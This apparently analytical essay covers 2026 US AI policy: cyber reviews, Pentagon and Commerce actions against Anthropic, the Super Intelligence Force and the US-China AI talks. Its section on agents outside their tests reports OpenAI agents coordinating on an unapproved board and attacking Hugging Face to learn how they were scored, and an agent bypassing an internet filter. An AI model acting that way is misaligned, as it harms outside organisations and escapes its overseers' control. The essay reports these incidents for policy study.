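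The survey's timing probably affected the answers. IST opened it on 30 April, soon after Mythos put hacking in the news, and closed it on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute reported incidents of their own soon afterwards. The same people might well have given higher estimates for loss of control if IST had surveyed them in August.

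### Demonstrated hacking or talk of catastrophe

There is a strong case that concern about hacking was the main cause of the order. Trump signed it less than two months after the announcement of Mythos, and the order covers only cyber capabilities. A House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Officials in this administration had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI the year before. They had heard warnings about extinction for years without setting up any such review, but after Mythos, banks had a problem they could explain to the treasury secretary.

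Anthropic's founders were among the people who worried about an AI catastrophe, and the company withheld Mythos because it thought the model was dangerous. A less cautious developer might have released a similar model, leaving officials to learn what it could do from the first attacks. Biden's memorandum had also told the NSA to prepare classified cyber tests well before any model made them urgent. This early concern about catastrophe probably helped the government respond quickly, but the order would very likely have followed Mythos even if nobody involved had believed AI might cause human extinction.

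Competition with China explains the limits on the order better than it explains the order itself. Trump wanted "global AI dominance" and feared slowing American companies down, which helps explain why participation is voluntary and why his officials exempted open-weight models. Competition does not explain why he wanted reviews at all after spending the previous year removing rules. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June directives as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance".

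Mythos explains why the government acted in June, but only partly why the NSA got the lead role, since CAISI already had agreements with the main developers and a mandate to test cyber capabilities. But the NSA had more hacking experts and could handle classified information, and officials already associated it with the danger that had alarmed them. Horizon suggests that if AI caused a similar shock in biology, other agencies would probably become more prominent. If the NSA took charge of biological risks instead, that would support Leicht's argument.

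An adviser on the survey said that 70% of the practitioners who answered its biology section thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of biological weapons. The order leaves out biological weapons, perhaps because the NSA has no obvious way to test for that risk, or perhaps only because Mythos had alarmed the White House about something else.

The Hugging Face attack is also hard to classify under the order, because it was both a cyberattack, which the NSA understands, and a loss of control, since nobody had told the agents to do it. A benchmark of cyber capabilities measures what a model can do when a tester asks it to break into a system. Officials could have learned from a high score that OpenAI's agents were able to attack a company like Hugging Face, but not that they would do so without being asked.

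## Export controls and a supply-chain designation used against Anthropic

The testing process set up by Executive Order 14409 is voluntary for companies. But in the first half of 2026, the government twice used compulsory powers against Anthropic, a company that warns of catastrophe from AI and also sells models to the military and the intelligence agencies. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models. In June, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two newest models. Neither department cited the risk of human extinction as a reason.

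### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a security problem, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

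In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person, which until recently few officials would have had time to piece together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

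The Pentagon held that commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If they did say this, it was a bad idea, because an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But the limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

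On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were understandable, but gave them until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government needed it.

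At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose so broad a ban. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), the government had until then used the designation only for companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei.

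### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in an appeal brief, and the company challenged it in two courts. The first law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

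Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on the 2010 law on 27 August. The Pentagon gave all its reasons in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions online. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model first.

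The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Michael had based much of that distrust on the company's statements to the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement.

Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that they had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open contract dispute. She ruled the designation unlawful but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

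On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Must the Pentagon find malicious intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
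| Could they act without hearing Anthropic first? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Court blocked the designation | Designation remains in force |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The majority thought the 2018 law did not require a bad motive, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought it did. But the courts interpreted much the same events differently on speech and urgency. The Iran war began within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the appeals court accepted that as a reason for haste.

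The war had already influenced the case in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the appeal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a conflict.

The September majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during a military operation would cause deaths. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they found it enough that Anthropic's training methods could constrain operations, even if the company could not change a model afterwards.

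A commander has good reason to worry about a model that might refuse an order. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so if that risk justifies a designation, the Pentagon could probably designate any of them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that will not send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk.

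America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's best argument, which is that a supplier's ability to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, can be an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude in their military work. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but she pointed to rules that seemed to do so.

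On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company can promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, contractors have to remove Anthropic's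 products from military work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Why Fable 5 left the market

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had told officials about a way around the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's concerns.

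SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the restriction covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 even though the rule did not apply to them.

It was unclear what Anthropic had to show to get a licence. One of the provisions Lutnick cited covers the risk that foreign military intelligence services will obtain a product, so the company would presumably have had to show that Chinese or Russian services could not use Fable 5. That is hard to prove about a product on general sale. Commerce had not published a technical standard for models to meet, but Mayer Brown suggested that the department might publish one once it had identified the capabilities that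 concerned it.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule for Mythos 5, but he did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

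Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that Lutnick's letter did not provide. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as calling for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### From chips to models

Lutnick adapted a tool the government had used on chips. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. In October the department turned this requirement into a general rule, so other companies could see what it covered. Chips are fairly easy to control because they are physical objects that someone has to ship.

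In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule. Weights are a file, so sending them abroad is still much like exporting a product.

The restriction on Fable 5 went further, because customers who use a model over the internet receive only its answers, while the weights stay in a data centre. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restriction, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

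There is a sensible reason to extend the controls from chips to access, since denying chips to China's intelligence services does little to keep powerful AI from them if they can rent a finished American model. But the military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but calls the requirement's scope unprecedented.

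### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security, in June 2026, the same month that Lutnick restricted Fable 5. It called for faster adoption of AI by the armed forces, partnerships with developers to protect their models, and a review of the rules on autonomous weapons.

The partnerships address the theft of model weights, which the Fable 5 restriction did not. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without an account or Anthropic's safeguards. Guarding the weights would therefore probably do more against a foreign intelligence service than checking customers' nationality, and it would not take the model away from legitimate users.

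The review of autonomous weapons matters for the dispute over "all lawful uses" because the meaning of that phrase depends on the rules in force. The main American policy on such weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Pentagon can revise this directive without Congress's approval. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" may therefore be agreeing to uses that the Pentagon did not allow when the company signed. This is a good argument for writing limits into a contract, though it does not show that Anthropic chose the right ones.

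Using AI more widely in the military is compatible with restricting foreign access to it, since a government that regards a model as a weapon will want to give it to its own forces and keep it from its enemies. The Pentagon's attempt a few months earlier to drive away the developer of some of the most capable models is harder to explain. Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos while defending the designation in court.

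### Whether Anthropic's warnings mattered

Both measures show how much officials can do with security powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. The law that Lin ruled on was meant for spies and saboteurs, and export controls were meant for goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. Officials most likely turned to these laws because there is no general law on dangerous AI models, as with Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023. These powers are hard to check because officials can act faster than courts can rule. Lin took almost six months to reach a final ruling on the designation, whereas Fable 5 was withdrawn and permitted again within 18 days.

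The events provide less evidence about the effect of extinction warnings. Demonstrated cyber capability is enough to explain the action on Fable 5, since the reports that prompted it concerned hacking. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic defended its limits mainly on grounds of reliability and civil liberties, and officials could have understood and rejected both arguments without knowing about existential risk.

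Anthropic's reputation may still have played a part. Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. In January, Amodei had published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". If Lin was right that officials were punishing the company for its public stance, its warnings about AI made it a target. The appeals court saw no such connection, and a contract dispute with a less outspoken company might have ended the same way.

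Opponents can also use a company's warnings against it. In November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The argument has some logic, because a company that calls its product potentially catastrophic should expect officials to want control over it. But the think tank made the argument eight months after the designation, so it is not evidence of why Hegseth acted.

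### The AI Now Institute's thesis

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published before these events, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that fear of extinction and of losing a race has displaced older safety standards and so made military use of AI easier. They begin with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to tolerate.

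No public body has settled on a comparable threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations have taken on that task, and that arguments about extinction and China let them treat ordinary accidents as an acceptable trade-off. Suppose an unreliable targeting system would kill 1,000 civilians by mistake. Someone who believed that adopting it quickly would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million could calculate that this would save about 8,000 lives on average, and might approve the system, whereas a fixed limit on accidental deaths would rule it out.

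Khlaaf and West also accuse developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" from engineering and weakening them. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A general-purpose model isn't built for one particular use, so good results on a developer's tests are little help in deciding whether it should choose targets. Khlaaf and West expect the resulting weaknesses to harm the United States, because adversaries could exploit unreliable systems in its defences and infrastructure.

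Hegseth's later conduct supports the part of Khlaaf and West's thesis about the race. In January 2026 he ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He has also said that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. This is very close to the reasoning they describe, although he might have wanted fewer limits on the military even without a rival.

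The part about existential risk has less support. Hegseth mocked people who hold such fears, and Anthropic, the company best known for them, refused to let Claude be used for the most dangerous military purpose. Khlaaf and West could reply that Anthropic had already done much to bring AI into the military by putting Claude on classified systems and accepting offensive cyber operations, while leaving itself to decide which uses were too risky. They would have a point, since two clauses in a private contract are a poor substitute for a public standard. But these facts do not show that fear of extinction led Anthropic to work with the Pentagon, because a company without that fear could have wanted the same contracts.

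Khlaaf and West may also make the past look more democratic than it was. Regulators could debate the safety of nuclear power in public, but Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb after secret advice. The Pentagon does have a standard for acceptable risk in military systems, so AI developers had a standard to displace. The most convincing evidence that they displaced it would be a military AI system that the Pentagon approved despite its failing a test that an older system would have had to pass.

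Their complaint about missing thresholds fits the Anthropic litigation better than their explanation of why the thresholds are missing. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable. Both later voted to uphold the designation. But the government had conceded that other companies' models were black boxes too. If unpredictability makes a model unfit for military use, the Pentagon needs a test that all its suppliers must pass, including those that agreed to "all lawful uses".

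## The 2026 warnings, the Super Intelligence Force and the US–China dialogue

Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were about who could use its models and for what. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and these break-ins dominated the news. By late September, more than a thousand employees of AI laboratories had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council. Trump responded with a voluntary accord and a task force under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. He also agreed to hold talks on AI with China.

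### Agents outside their tests

The largest incident took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents it meant to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

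At the end of July, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most work on its most capable models.

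The incidents showed that agents can leave a test and coordinate an attack without instructions. The claim that agents could ever do so in a way that nobody could stop remains a forecast. Some of what happened was bad laboratory practice, and someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can say that all of it was. But OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, which is a reason to doubt that companies would notice a more serious escape in time.

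### What the warnings asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

No company can take the other two steps alone. A laboratory that slows down by itself may lose customers and staff to one that does not. If laboratories agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei's second step therefore probably needs the government's permission, though not necessarily an order.

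Amodei and Altman warned the Security Council on 23 September of a risk to everyone. This was close to a textbook attempt at macrosecuritization, since they spoke on behalf of humanity to the body where the great powers deal with threats to peace. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions. Amodei and Altman also had an interest in the Council's response, because slower AI development suits companies that are already ahead, much as the Baruch Plan suited the United States, which already had the bomb.

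The warnings continued after the midterm elections. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang had earlier used a newspaper advertisement to tell Trump to win the AI war. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, and called for leaving the "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted the essay and said Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

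By then the government's official term for all AI was "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump adopted it in an order of 29 September, Eastern Eye reports, arguing that "AI" no longer fit the most advanced systems and telling officials to propose a federal definition. If the term covers all AI, officials have no separate word for the superintelligence that Wang fears and Ansari wants to ban.

### The White House Accord

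Trump at first dismissed the safety debate. In mid-September, Axios reported, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He responded to the debate on 29 September by hosting AI executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. They can withdraw without breaking any law. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-regulation", according to Eastern Eye, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

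Listed companies already use these ordinary tools of corporate governance to keep their accounts accurate. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own rules on testing agents, which would have some value after the summer's incidents. But an auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its rules, and somebody else has to decide whether the rules are strict enough. The Accord comes closest to meeting Amodei's request for evaluators inside the companies, but it does nothing to slow development.

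### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its purpose is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) quotes him. He named four leaders:

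- Jay Clayton, the chair, who as director of national intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had written the memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law;
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

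The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It is supposed to consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. Trump did not name anyone from CAISI or a health agency to the group, although others may join.

Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, relying on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the group's charter is to review the risks of AI and how the government now learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

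The summer's break-ins probably prompted the review of incident reporting. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and a good reporting system would shorten that delay. The review therefore covers loss of control, at least once it has caused an incident. Amodei wanted to make such incidents less likely by slowing down, but most of the charter's reported tasks concern what officials should do after one. The phrase "existing authorities" also suggests that new laws are unlikely, although Clayton's report could still recommend a larger role for the government.

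Clayton told the Journal, "The risk of not being first is high." Amodei could agree, since Anthropic also wants the United States to stay ahead of China. They differ over what to do with a lead. Amodei, like Aschenbrenner before him, wants to use some of it to slow down. Neither Trump's announcement nor the reported charter includes a criterion for when the country would be far enough ahead to do that, and a group whose first duty is to stay ahead will find it easy to decide that the lead is still too small.

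### The Justice Department's version

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. In Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche describes it as a way to work with Clayton and keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology.

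The law firm Bracewell's guide, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), lists the task force's duties. It will be the department's contact with Clayton's group, recommend enforcement priorities, keep investigators from interfering with each other's work, and write guidance on prosecuting crimes that involve AI. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. If asked, prosecutors will have to notify the task force before bringing charges in cases involving AI.

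The memorandum lists its targets as foreign states and those they sponsor, transnational criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These are all people who misuse AI, and the list does not mention agents that act on their own, though prosecutors could perhaps charge a developer whose agents attacked someone. A prosecutor's main tool is a criminal charge, which needs a defendant, so issue ownership would predict this narrowing from a justice department. It would probably have happened without any talk of national security.

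### How much of this is security policy

Trump's choice of Clayton as his second AI adviser is the strongest sign that AI has become a security matter. Clayton runs the intelligence community, while the first adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist. But Clayton had held his intelligence job only since August. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, where auditors and board committees like the Accord's are common. Trump may have chosen Clayton more for who he is than for the office he holds. If the Force's staff and files stayed with the intelligence agencies after Clayton left, that would be better evidence that the agencies had taken charge of AI.

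Ferguson's seat is also evidence against a simple takeover by security agencies. The FTC can investigate a company for misleading customers about safety even when there is no foreign enemy. If Trump accepted Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown, the companies would want assurances that the FTC would not sue them for it. Nothing public suggests that Trump gave Ferguson the seat for that reason, and consumer protection is the simpler explanation.

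The Force has no reported power to stop a model's release, and it does not change the NSA's role in testing. Trump also did not speak like a securitizing actor, because he did not present AI as a threat to survival. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", as VOA reports, and rejected "globalist regulation". He was more alarmed about coming second. "But whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters the next day, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Trump wants to protect the American lead from China and from regulators.

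The warnings may still have influenced the timing. The Accord and the Force came within 22 days of Amodei's essay, when lawmakers in both parties were calling for action and the midterm elections were a month away. Voters overwhelmingly wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so Trump had reason to show that someone was in charge. But the break-ins had alarmed the same lawmakers, and nobody can separate the two effects without drafts or testimony. Rivalry with China best explains the Force's stated purpose, and the break-ins best explain its work on incidents.

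### From Geneva to Washington

If Washington and Beijing both saw AI as a danger to humanity, it would most likely show in their talks. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024 in Geneva. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. But that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

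The next round of talks took place in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, Trump received Xi in Washington, and the White House announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

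The two governments described the talks differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing sees them as a way to advance the technology. On 29 September, four days after the White House announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

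On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Safety researchers have requested similar things for years. Exchanging testing practice also conflicts with the secrecy of American testing, because Bessent cannot share the NSA's classified benchmark with Beijing. He could share the kind of unclassified work that CAISI does.

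Bessent, a finance minister, runs these talks. He has worried about AI since Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the banks, but he more likely has the role because he and He Lifeng already met regularly about trade. Giving a new subject to existing negotiators fits issue ownership well, though the owner here is not a security agency. The arrangement gives AI regular attention from two powerful officials. It also puts AI alongside tariffs and farm purchases, so a dispute over soybeans could delay talks on how to stop a runaway agent.

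### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This covers far more than the nuclear agreement of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

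Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much a human must do to be "involved" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target a machine has chosen is involved in the decision but has little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

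Trump gave up little by making the promise, because Pentagon policy already calls for human judgment over the use of force. The promise might still be useful if Trump's review of that policy loosens it. Frudd mentions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and that Congress has not passed two bills by Senator Mark Kelly meant to preserve human accountability in military AI. A law would bind Hegseth, unlike Bessent's statement in a television interview.

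Xi came closer than Trump to speaking for everyone. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he said China and the United States should coordinate to keep AI under human control at all times. Sears thought great powers needed to talk about shared danger in this way, and China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed similar concerns. China gives up little by saying this because it is behind, and a joint slowdown would hold back American companies most. Trump opposed global rules in public, but he told reporters after the trip that the two countries would work on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety. He ruled out anything that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

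Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI. If the American negotiator really believes that all such attacks come from Chinese models, the incident channel will carry warnings in only one direction.

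The two governments continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Neither government called off the AI talks over the new restrictions, which is a modest sign that they can keep the talks separate from the chip dispute.

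The exchange that the White House had promised by November was separate from the summit. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that both sides confirmed it for the 27th, with preparations running through the trade talks. As of 23 November, it had not yet taken place. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether the three powers mean the same thing by safety

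Global Times reports that Xi warned of AI's "safety risks", while EconoTimes reports that he warned of its "security risks". Both translations are defensible because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, but an American reader would see safety risks as a matter for engineers and security risks as a matter for intelligence agencies.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than translation. They analysed official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025, to find out which ideas each government connects with safety. These included laws such as the EU's AI Act, executive measures such as Biden's 2023 order, and strategies such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

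Their method looks at the company that words keep. A computer moves a window of 15 words along each text and records which terms appear in the same window. It then scores each pair by how much more often the terms meet than chance would predict. The score for two terms *x* and *y*, called normalised pointwise mutual information, is

log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ −log p(x, y),

where p(x, y) is the share of windows that contain both terms. A score of 0 means that the terms meet as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they only ever appear together. Pairs with high enough scores become links in a network, along with some frequent pairs involving key words such as "safety". Guo and Zhang then measured which terms had the most links (degree centrality) and which were linked to other well-connected terms (eigenvector centrality).

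| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
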